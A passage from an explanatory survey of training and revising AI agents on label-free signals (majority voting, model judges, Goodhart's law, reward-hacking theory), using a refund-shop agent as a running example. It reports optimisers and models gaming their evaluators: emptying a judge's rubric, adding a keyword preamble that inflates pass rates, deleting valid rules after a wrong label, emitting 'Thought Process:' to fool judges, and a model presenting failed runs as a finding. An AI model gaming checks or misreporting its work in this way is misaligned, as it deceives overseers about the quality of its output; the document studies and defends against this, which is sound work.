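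The next experiment used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, every label was wrong and the votes were becoming unanimous, yet accuracy on two other benchmarks had risen. The small training set thus protected the model's general ability but not its answers to the training questions.

This distinction explains an apparent counterexample from Wang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, which it could hardly solve, and tested it on the same problems. Nearly all the labels were wrong throughout training. The share of outputs that agreed with the majority approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. If the refund shop trained its agent on a few disputed requests, the agent's other work might be unaffected, but it could become certain of the wrong refund in those cases.

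### Whether wrong votes cancel out

Each training update adds up the changes computed from a whole batch of questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this is why voting can work even when many labels are wrong. They estimate that, at practical batch sizes, a question contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's outputs for that question. The rest comes from other questions, so a wrong label does little harm unless many other wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

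If the errors have no common direction, quadrupling the batch only doubles their sum, while the useful signal quadruples. Wilson and colleagues express the remaining error relative to the signal as:

(error ÷ signal)² = ε × (s_e² ÷ s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1) × ρ_e) ÷ (1 + (B − 1) × ρ_g)

Here *B* is the number of questions and ε is the share whose majority answer is wrong. The terms s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of one question's error and true signal, respectively. The terms ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors and the true signals, respectively, align across questions.

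Suppose 30% of the majorities are wrong, errors and signals are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.022, a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated, the ratio falls from 0.21 with 256 questions to 0.04 with 10,000. If the errors align as closely as the true signals do, it falls only from 0.35 to 0.30.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models by comparing the updates that different rewards produce on the same outputs. They measured similarity by the cosine between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The figures below are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

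| Source of the reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True rewards, some flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| True rewards, some flipped according to length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| True rewards, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True rewards, some flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

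The length-based flips penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. This gave the errors a common direction, and at 31% they reversed the update. The majority vote's errors were about as unrelated as those of a random reward.

Learning carried over between questions. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote and tested it on 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training data. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would change.

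The evidence covers only early training, however. The runs lasted 20 steps, and the model trained on true answers was already ahead by then. Its majority answer was right on 84.5% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 77.2% for the vote-trained model and 74.7% before training. The comparison of updates also leaves out questions on which every sampled output was wrong, because true rewards give no direction there. Voting often still pushes the model toward a wrong answer on those questions.

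Wang and colleagues look at the labels themselves and separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong. A small sample may not reflect the model's real preference, or the model may really prefer a wrong answer. For a question with two possible answers, let *p* be the probability of a right answer and *m* the number of samples. Then:

chance that the vote misses the model's real favourite ≤ e^(−2m(p − ½)²)

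With 256 samples, this limit is 0.6% whether *p* is 60% or 40%, so the label is right at least 99.4% of the time at 60% and wrong at least 99.4% of the time at 40%. More samples reduce sampling error but make a wrong preference look more certain. In a related experiment, Ye and colleagues raised the number of outputs per question from 8 to 64, which made each training step five times slower and hardly changed average performance.

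The two arguments are compatible because one concerns the label on a single question and the other concerns the sum of many updates. The vote on the $28 refund can be wrong while the model still learns to read the fee clause from the rest of the batch. This requires most of the signal to be correct and the remaining errors to be unrelated to each other. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when a misconception affects many questions, or when training repeats the same questions until the errors accumulate. The AIME 2025 run repeated the same 30 problems up to 240 times, with hardly any correct labels to offset the wrong ones.

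Wilson and colleagues' advice to use fresh and varied questions is harder to reconcile with the collapse that He and colleagues saw on 17,000 problems. The length of training may explain the difference. Wilson and colleagues found that errors accumulated slightly faster over nine consecutive steps than unrelated errors would. Such a small common direction in the errors could matter little over 20 steps and a great deal over 1,000, but nobody has yet followed it that far.

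Voting is likely to fail for a refund agent. If the agent misreads the cancellation policy, it will make the same mistake on every late cancellation, and a larger batch will contain more copies of that mistake.

### Remedies and the information they add

Some remedies use only the model's own outputs. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an answer only when agreement is strong and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. A two-thirds threshold would skip the refund question, where agreement was only 45%, but it would accept a question on which the model gave the same wrong answer 90% of the time. Because training increases agreement, more wrong majorities could pass the threshold later.

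Wang and colleagues make smaller updates where agreement is weak. Their full method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, though two of those 24 were ties in which every method collapsed. They acknowledge that their approach addresses sampling error and cannot detect a wrong preference.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority vote discards everything except the winning answer. Ye and colleagues instead reward each answer by its share of the sample. In the refund question, the answer $28 would receive a reward of 0.40 instead of 0, but $33 would still receive a larger reward.

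The paper's main remedy, OM-GRPO, still calculates agreement from the final answers but excludes the answer tokens from the update. The model can therefore raise its reward only by changing its reasoning, not by simply making "12" more likely everywhere.

| Average over nine benchmarks | Before training | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
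| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

For methods that collapsed late, Ye and colleagues reported the version that scored best on a labelled validation set, so the table understates the practical advantage of a stable method. OM-GRPO remained stable through ten passes over the data, but training collapsed again when the answer tokens received 75% of their usual update. Masking the answer tokens gives the model no information about which answer is right, so if most runs reason that a cancelled order means a full refund, OM-GRPO strengthens that reasoning whether or not it is correct.

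A check from outside the model can correct a wrong preference. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes adding a tool check to the vote, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before training reinforces it. In mathematics, a formal proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof even if few of the model's outputs contain it. However, someone must first state the problem in the checker's language, and that statement must match the original question. For refunds, a program could calculate the amount from the order time and the fee. This would replace the vote on the amount, but the program could not judge the explanation.

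A model may be able to check its own work on tasks that are much easier to check than to solve. A study by He and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, using the same model to write the solutions and judge them. The model briefly learned to exploit its own judgements, but their accuracy then recovered to somewhat above 50% and true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. This method differs from a vote because the judge can calculate the result and compare it with the target.

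Engineers can also add information before reinforcement learning starts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on worked solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems, all with correct final answers. The model then improved under majority voting, and improved more after additional training on mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not help. The preparation used thousands of labels, although the voting stage needed none.

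### Warning signs that need no labels

An engineer can track several measures during training without knowing any right answers. The number of different answers in a batch helps detect the worst failure. If the model suddenly gives the same answer to 128 unrelated mathematics problems, something has gone wrong. This count is less informative for a refund agent that only decides whether to pay or refuse, because many requests should get the same answer. Sudden changes in output length or repetition can reveal the failures typical of confidence rewards.

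The share of outputs that agree with the majority is much harder to interpret, because it rises both when a model learns to solve a problem and when it settles on a wrong answer. It approached 100% in the AIME 2025 run, where accuracy fell to zero, and also when He and colleagues trained on 32 ordinary problems, where the answers remained mostly right. Wilson and colleagues found that agreement rose almost as fast in a model trained on true answers as in one trained to agree with itself.

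Entropy has the same weakness, since it falls in both cases. Stopping training at a set level of agreement would therefore interrupt some useful runs and come too late for others. To tell the cases apart, the shop needs the correct refund for at least some requests. Twenty refunds worked out by an employee would be enough to distinguish a model that is nearly always right from one that is nearly always wrong, but not to detect a drop in accuracy of a few points.

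## Revising an agent on the verdict of a model judge

A model judge can sometimes correct a mistake that most of the agent's answers share, which a vote among those answers cannot do. The judge can read the fee clause and the order time and reject a promise of $33 even if it appears in nine out of ten runs. Many improvement loops therefore use two other models, an optimiser that rewrites the agent's prompt or code and a judge that grades the results. The loop keeps a rewrite if the average grade rises, so the judge's errors affect which version of the agent it keeps.

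Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running such loops in production. The loops covered ten suites, or sets of test cases, with nine on contracts and compliance policies and one on software quality. Wahi recorded eleven ways the evaluation failed and developed a system called PROCTOR to contain them.

### How PROCTOR divides the work

In a simple loop, one model may see the test environment and also propose, approve and apply changes. PROCTOR divides these powers among separate roles so that no role can complete a bad change alone.

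| Role | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Runs the tests, keeps the records and applies approved changes | Applies only what has passed the checks and the auditor |
| Critic | Explains why training cases failed | May not write prompt text |
| Optimiser | Turns the explanation into a small change to the prompt | Cannot run tests or apply the change |
| Auditor (also called the Teacher) | Grades the proposed change against a rubric | Cannot write or apply a change |

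Only the orchestrator has tools. The other three are models that start each iteration with no memory of previous iterations, so everything carried over is in the prompt and the orchestrator's scorecard, where people can read it.

The auditor reads the proposed text but has no information about how the agent performs with it. The agent's outputs are scored separately. In the compliance suites, a program compares the agent's verdict on a clause with a human reviewer's, and a model judge compares the two explanations. In the two contract suites, a model judge decides whether the output satisfies a written statement of what it should contain.

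Wahi also ran a simpler loop to improve a judge that rated the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. An optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores.

### How faults in the score steer the revisions

In an early prototype of the simpler loop, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote free-form text with no ratings, and the program that collected the ratings reported no error and recorded every rating as 3. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the emptied prompt as the best version. A person later found the mistake.

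A constant score can beat a real judge on this measure. Suppose experts rate four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge is off by 1.25 points on average. A constant score of 3 is off by only 0.5, even though it doesn't distinguish good code from bad. Checking whether the ratings varied at all would have exposed the problem.

A model that reads the results may not notice such a fault either. The research group Epoch AI asked models to do some of its work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

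Another of Wahi's cases began with a wrong reference label. A program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular piece of text. If it didn't find that text, it labelled the clause compliant, even where the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. One agreement was labelled compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

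An optimiser that edits a prompt responds to a handful of failures, so labelling errors are less likely to cancel out than in a large training batch. One wrong label can lead it to remove a rule that applies to hundreds of contracts.

In the third case, the optimiser found a weakness nobody had pointed out. The judge that compared explanations gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

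Some of the explanations that now passed may have been right all along. The same judge had once failed an agent for objecting that the contractor could not control a revenue target. The reviewer had objected to the same clause because it belonged in a different type of contract. Both objections were valid, but the agent's lacked the expected phrase. Even so, anyone reading the higher pass rate would have believed that the agent had become much better at its work.

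### From self-refinement to training against a judge

Wahi cites two papers from 2024 as close precedents. Alexander Pan and colleagues, in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, showed that reward hacking can arise while a model is in use, through the text it gets back, with no change to its weights. Jane Pan and colleagues, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, showed that a model repeatedly revising its work can begin to exploit the evaluator that grades it. The preamble of standard terms is a later example from production.

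Most later experiments have trained the model's weights against a judge, which applies more pressure. Gupta and Joshi review several. Some judges approve an answer that is only a colon or a phrase that usually opens a chain of reasoning. When researchers trained a model against such a judge, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge approved. Training the judges further on the text that had fooled them prevented these collapses, but a new search still found text that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

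In an experiment with eight biases planted in judges, models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Models took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task. An auditing agent that had no information about the judge flagged all six runs in which a model exploited a bias, so a reader of the outputs may recognise hacking without knowing which bias caused it.

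Gupta and Joshi also report that judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If both error rates were 19%, J would be 0.62, and purely random errors at that rate would only slow learning. The damage therefore suggests the judges' errors were systematic.

A more accurate judge does not help if its rubric leaves out something important. In a medical experiment with a weak judge, the share of newly credited rubric items that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, that share did not grow. But when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A model can therefore meet more of a rubric's criteria without producing answers that other judges prefer. Those judges have their own biases,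 so the answers did not necessarily become worse for patients.

### Six attempts to improve a judge

Model judges usually err by approving too much. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, one model judge approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker approved no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

Wahi saw the same leniency in the ratings of code. One service requested memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave its robustness 4 out of 5 and praised its conventional names, while a human expert gave it 1. Other code contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a 4 and called the error handling defensive. The judge had read the relevant lines but misjudged their effect, so telling it to read more carefully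 would probably not have helped.

Judges can also fail an agent for missing something trivial. One contract contained a stray semicolon and an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal. The agent reported the term as the main violation, and the judge failed the agent for not reporting the semicolon.

Wahi tried to correct the code judge by revising its instructions. The last two columns compare its ratings with the reference scores.

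| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

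Four rounds of changes to the content brought no improvement. In the sixth round, Wahi left the rubric alone and required the judge to write its reasons before its score. A language model writes one token at a time, so a score that comes first cannot depend on the reasons that follow it, and the model tends to justify the score it has already given. Wahi concludes that constraining the order in which the judge writes works better than giving it advice, which it can ignore.

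The evidence for this is thin. The agreement figures correspond to 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28 exact matches out of 54 directories. The last change gained five matches over the previous round but only three over the original rubric. The improvement may well be real, since repeating an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case, but each figure comes from a single run with one family of models.

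Engineers supplied the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 directories. A model that Wahi's team had tuned to match the engineers scored the other 39, so most of the table measures whether one model agrees with another. The final prompt matched 80% of the scores on the 15 directories used to tune the judge, which implies that it matched about 41% on the rest. The judge may have overfitted to those 15, or the model's scores may differ from those engineers would have given.

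Wahi proposes splitting the judge's work among four models. One collects facts, two argue for and against a high score, and the fourth decides. Certain confirmed defects would automatically limit the score. This design is untested, and similar limits brought no improvement when Wahi wrote them into the rubric in rounds 3 and 5.

### Checks that the judge cannot overrule

PROCTOR's main safeguard is a fixed order of authority. The orchestrator first runs four mechanical checks on a proposed change. It rejects a change that

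- adds more than one example to the prompt
- makes more than two edits to the instructions, or five if the critic has called for a restructuring
- tells the agent to read files, search, run commands or call outside services
- prevents the prompt from loading properly or alters the required output format.

If a change fails any of these, the auditor cannot approve it. If it passes, the auditor grades it, and the orchestrator applies it only with the auditor's approval. The orchestrator then runs the agent again on the training cases and keeps the change only if:

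pass rate with the change ≥ pass rate without it

This order also saves money because the mechanical checks cost almost nothing. In one run with 100 cases, the tests used about 45 million tokens, while the critic, optimiser and auditor together used about 15,000.

Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals in roughly fifty iterations. Six followed a drop in the pass rate, including one from 88.9% to 33.3%. Another three involved changes that told the agent to use files or commands, and two involved changes that added too many examples. Of the remaining two, one was the emptied rubric, and the other involved an agent that passed a planted case no honest agent could pass.

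Wahi describes each of the 13 as a bad change that the system stopped, but at least three don't fit that description. The loop had already selected the emptied rubric when a person discovered it. The two changes with too many examples may have been harmless, because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed only one. There was also no comparison loop without the checks, so we can't tell from the count how much the checks improved the agents.

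Wahi acknowledges that the auditor has the same weakness as any other model judge. It had approved all six changes that later lowered the pass rate. It also reads text that another model wrote to persuade it. After a rejection, the optimiser may try up to three times and can see the auditor's objections, so a draft that passes on the third attempt may be better or may only be better at satisfying the auditor.

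The final comparison of pass rates is arithmetic, but in the contract suites a model judge decides which cases pass. The preamble of standard terms could pass all four mechanical checks, and it raised the pass rate. Only the auditor could have stopped it, by asking whether the new instruction would still be right for an unseen case, and for a reason related to the work. A limit on contract length passes this test if it comes from a professional standard but fails if the optimiser inferred it from three failed cases, even if the wording is identical. No fixed rule can tell the two apart, because the difference lies in where the number came from.

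Fixed rules can also be wrong. A program tested whether the agent had quoted the right passage by counting the words its quotation shared with the reviewer's and dividing by the number of words that appeared in either. It required a score of at least 0.5. If the reviewer quoted a 30-word passage and the agent quoted only the 12 decisive words, the agent would score 0.4 and fail, although human readers accepted such quotations. In the refund shop, a mechanical check is a good way to prevent the optimiser from changing the 30-day deadline, but a poor way to decide whether a refusal was polite.

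Most of Wahi's suites have fewer than 20 cases, and all come from document review or code assessment. They show that these failures happen in real loops, but they are too small and too similar to show how common the failures are.

### A better agent can be harder to judge

A judge's error rates can change even if the agent never learns to exploit the judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model judge the solutions without seeing the right answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the weak model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

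The weaker models contradicted themselves and made other visible mistakes. The stronger ones made fewer of these, but they might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer, which is much harder to spot.

Suppose the same thing happened in the refund shop. The agent improves until it fails in 500 of 10,000 conversations instead of 2,000, while the judge's detection rate falls from 68% to 17%. The judge would find 1,360 failures before the improvement and 85 afterwards, so failures would appear to have fallen by a factor of 16 when they had really fallen by a factor of 4.

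Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one agent at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how much this effect increases exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. But the explanation does not depend on how the agent improved, so the same effect may well occur within a single loop.

A stronger judge may not solve the problem. In the mathematics tests, using GPT-4o to filter the answers of strong models helped only slightly more than using the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, though newer judges may do better. Hard problems also led to more false alarms, because the judges often worked out their own answer first and compared it with the one they were grading. In 39% of the false alarms on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. A refund judge could similarly reject a correct amount after miscalculating a complicated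 order.

### Why more judges add little

Another possible remedy is to let several judges vote. This works well if their errors are unrelated, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that they are not. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of judges correlated and converted the average into a number of independent votes:

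effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges (*k* = 9) and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.128, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel agreed with the reference label on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of language problems, the best single judge beat the panel, though finding the best judge requires reference labels. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 items, and a loop that treated unanimity as proof would have accepted all of those verdicts, although 9.1% were wrong.

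Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel had only about 2.7 effective votes. It had about 2.0 when the judges chose the better of two chatbot responses, a task closer to grading an agent. Kohli did not test judges on whole agent runs.

Asking the nine models to reason step by step raised the correlation and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. This is compatible with Wahi's finding, which concerns one judge and a different task, but engineers should test how written reasons affect their own judge.

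Choosing judges from different companies helped less than one might expect. Models from the same family were only slightly more likely to share errors, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families. Using a different model as the judge may still help with another bias, because model judges can favour text that they generated themselves, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which Wahi cites. If the refund shop used the same model as agent and judge, the judge might favour the agent's replies over an employee's better ones, and optimising for its verdicts would then do little to make the agent write more like the employee.

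## Deciding how far to optimise an imperfect signal

Better judges and larger panels reduce a signal's errors but don't remove them, so the refund shop has to decide how hard to optimise its signal. For example, it has to decide how many prompts to compare and how far to let the agent move from a version that works. More optimisation nearly always raises the score, but whether it also improves the agent's work depends on what kind of error the score contains.

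### Four ways a measure fails under pressure

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four, which would look like this in the refund shop:

| Variant | What goes wrong | In the refund shop | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks favourable errors | The prompt with the fewest complaints partly had an easy week | Expect less than the score suggests, and measure again |
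| Extremal | The best scores lie outside the range where score and target moved together | Complaints usually track botched refunds, but only an agent that pays everyone gets close to zero | Stay near familiar behaviour |
| Causal | Raising the measure leaves untouched what it used to reflect | Satisfied customers often say thanks, so the shop has its agent ask for thanks | Test whether the change itself helps customers |
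| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals adapts to the measure | Customers learn that complaining gets them paid, and complain about correct refusals | Remove the payoff for gaming the measure |

The goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned are a causal case, because good conversations had led to goodbyes, not the reverse. Several variants can occur together. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. For example, a shop that has only seen complaint rates between 3% and 6% has no data on how an agent with a 0.5% rate behaves.

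*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this grouping because the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. That variant is the mildest of the four, but it affects every imperfect measure and is easy to calculate.

### What the best of 100 prompts is worth

Let T be the true quality of a prompt and E the error in its score, so that:

score = T + E

Suppose T and E are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If an engineer sees only the score, nothing distinguishes one part from the other, so both have the same expected value. Since they add up to the score, each is half of it on average. With unequal variances, the split follows their sizes:

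expected T = score × variance of T ÷ (variance of T + variance of E)

Now the shop tries 100 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.414. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt therefore scores about 2.51 × 1.414 = 3.55, and its expected true quality is half of that, 1.77.

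Suppose the prompts have an average pass rate of 80%, their true rates vary with a standard deviation of one point, and the shop tests each on 1,600 conversations, which adds a sampling error of about one point. The winner will pass about 83.5% of the time in the test, but its true pass rate will be about 81.8%. A new test on other conversations would reveal this difference, but not one caused by a judge's bias toward the prompt's phrasing, because the same judge would award the extra points again.

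With 10,000 prompts, the winner's expected score rises to 5.45 and its true quality to 2.72. The shop gains less than one point of quality for a hundred times the work, and the gap between score and quality grows. But a higher score still means a better prompt on average, so in this model the only reason to stop is the work of searching.

### Rare but very large errors

This conclusion changes if the error is usually small but occasionally enormous. Suppose that, on top of its normal error, the judge has a glitch that adds 20 points to the score of one prompt in a hundred, regardless of quality. With ten prompts, the chance that at least one is glitched is about 10%, and the winner's expected quality is 0.99. Searching 100 prompts instead raises that chance to 63% and lowers the winner's expected quality to 0.77.

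A glitch of fixed size does limited damage, because a very large search finds many glitched prompts and can pick a good one among them. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases, a larger search keeps finding larger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such an error is independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields outputs no better than average. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

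Their main result concerns a common safeguard. Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = sum over all outputs of P × log(P ÷ Q)

Here Q is the probability of an output under the original model, and P is its probability under the new one. Kwa and colleagues show that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies (ways of behaving) earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model.

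Suppose one reply in ten million triggers an error that adds 100,000 points to its reward. A model that writes such replies once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 100. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.008, compared with 3.6 for picking the best of 100 replies. The other 999 replies in every thousand are the same as before, so the customers notice no improvement. If the error were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, replies that rare would score only about 5.2 points above average, and the same change would raise the average reward by 0.005.

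This result requires a heavy tail, though the error need not be independent of quality, and it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely move the model far from the original than produce one of these policies. They examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. The highest-scoring text their search produced was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 for a gain of only 0.026 points.

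Optimisation can still be unsafe when the error has a light tail, if the error depends on quality. In an example from the same paper, the score is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to middling outputs, because only for them can noise raise the score much. A refund judge that is reliable on clear cases and erratic on ambiguous ones would have this weakness.

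El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law *weak* when further optimisation is useless for the target and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which applies. The shop can rarely observe that tail, because a small sample usually misses the largest errors.

### What counts as reward hacking

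Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy can be hacked. A proxy and a target are *hackable* if two possible versions of the agent, A and B, exist such that:

J(A) < J(B) on the proxy, and J(A) > J(B) on the target

J is the average total reward that a version earns. Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a cleaning robot whose owner values an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen equally. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If it gets a reward for the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms it cleans can raise its score while lowering the true value.

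That protection disappears if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, scores 0.6 on the second proxy and has a true value of 0.6. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores only 0.5 on the proxy, but its true value is 1.5. The paper's main theorem shows more generally that, across all policies including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the target does, or if either the proxy or the target gives all policies the same value. Language models sample their words at random, so practically any useful proxy for them is hackable.

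The theorem shows only that a harmful improvement exists, not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. It also covers versions that do well on the target but badly on the proxy, which pose no danger when optimising for high proxy scores. For a finite set of versions that behave differently, such as ten candidate prompts, a useful and unhackable proxy always exists, though it may not be the one the shop uses. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking in practice means restricting the possible policies or limiting the optimisation.

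Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a less strict definition. They compare the agent with a *base policy*, such as the model before training. The proxy must correlate with the target in the base policy's ordinary behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the target lower than under the base policy. By this standard, an agent that improved on the target and then lost half of the gain has been over-optimised but has not hacked its reward.

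Whichever definition the shop uses, only part of the drift in a loop without reference labels is reward hacking:

- An agent that hands every disputed refusal to an employee is hacking its reward.
- If the shop adopts a prompt that happened to face easy customers, the loop has fitted noise. The agent has exploited nothing and may be no worse than before.
- If the optimiser reacts to a false alarm by adding a rule, such as a guard against a failure that never happened, it has "fixed" behaviour that was right.

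This distinction matters for the repair because a new sample can reveal luck, but only trusted verdicts can reveal a hack or a mistaken fix. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a strategy is a hack. For example, an agent that hands over more angry customers could be avoiding work or showing good judgement. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) therefore uses narrow definitions written for each test environment.

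*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes actual hacks that exploit a flawed reward from those that exploit a flawed environment. If the agent pays everyone because the reward counts only complaints, the shop needs a different reward. If it has found a way to close conversations before customers can rate them, the flaw is in the environment, and the shop needs to repair the software.

### The first measured curves

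Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the target score rises and falls as optimisation continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

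They used reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes the initial gain and β the decline. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero, which is at d = α ÷ 2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. In an invented example where α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at a gold score of 1.0 when it picks from about 150 answers. Picking from 60,000 lowers the gold score to 0.66, even though the proxy score is higher.

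Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with searches of up to 60,000, so the larger searches tested its predictions. Independent, normally distributed error could not have produced the decline. They attribute most of the decline to the extremal variant, because the optimised answers became unlike those the proxy had learned from.

Larger proxies had a smaller β and so declined less. More data also helped, but below roughly 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n for a similar gain, so the safe distance for one method is a poor guide to the safe distance for another.

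The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a reason to collect fresh labels. If an engineer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new proxy for each, the gold score rises by β × d × log k, provided that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. This supports Cursor's preference for training on recent data, but its new data are user reactions rather than verdicts from a trusted judge, and reactions with the same bias as before would not bring the gain.

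The numbers from these experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the models came from the GPT-3 series. The experiments also used the gold model as the truth, so they did not measure any difference between what labellers approve and what people want. The shape of the curve has held up better, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

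### How much optimisation the data can support

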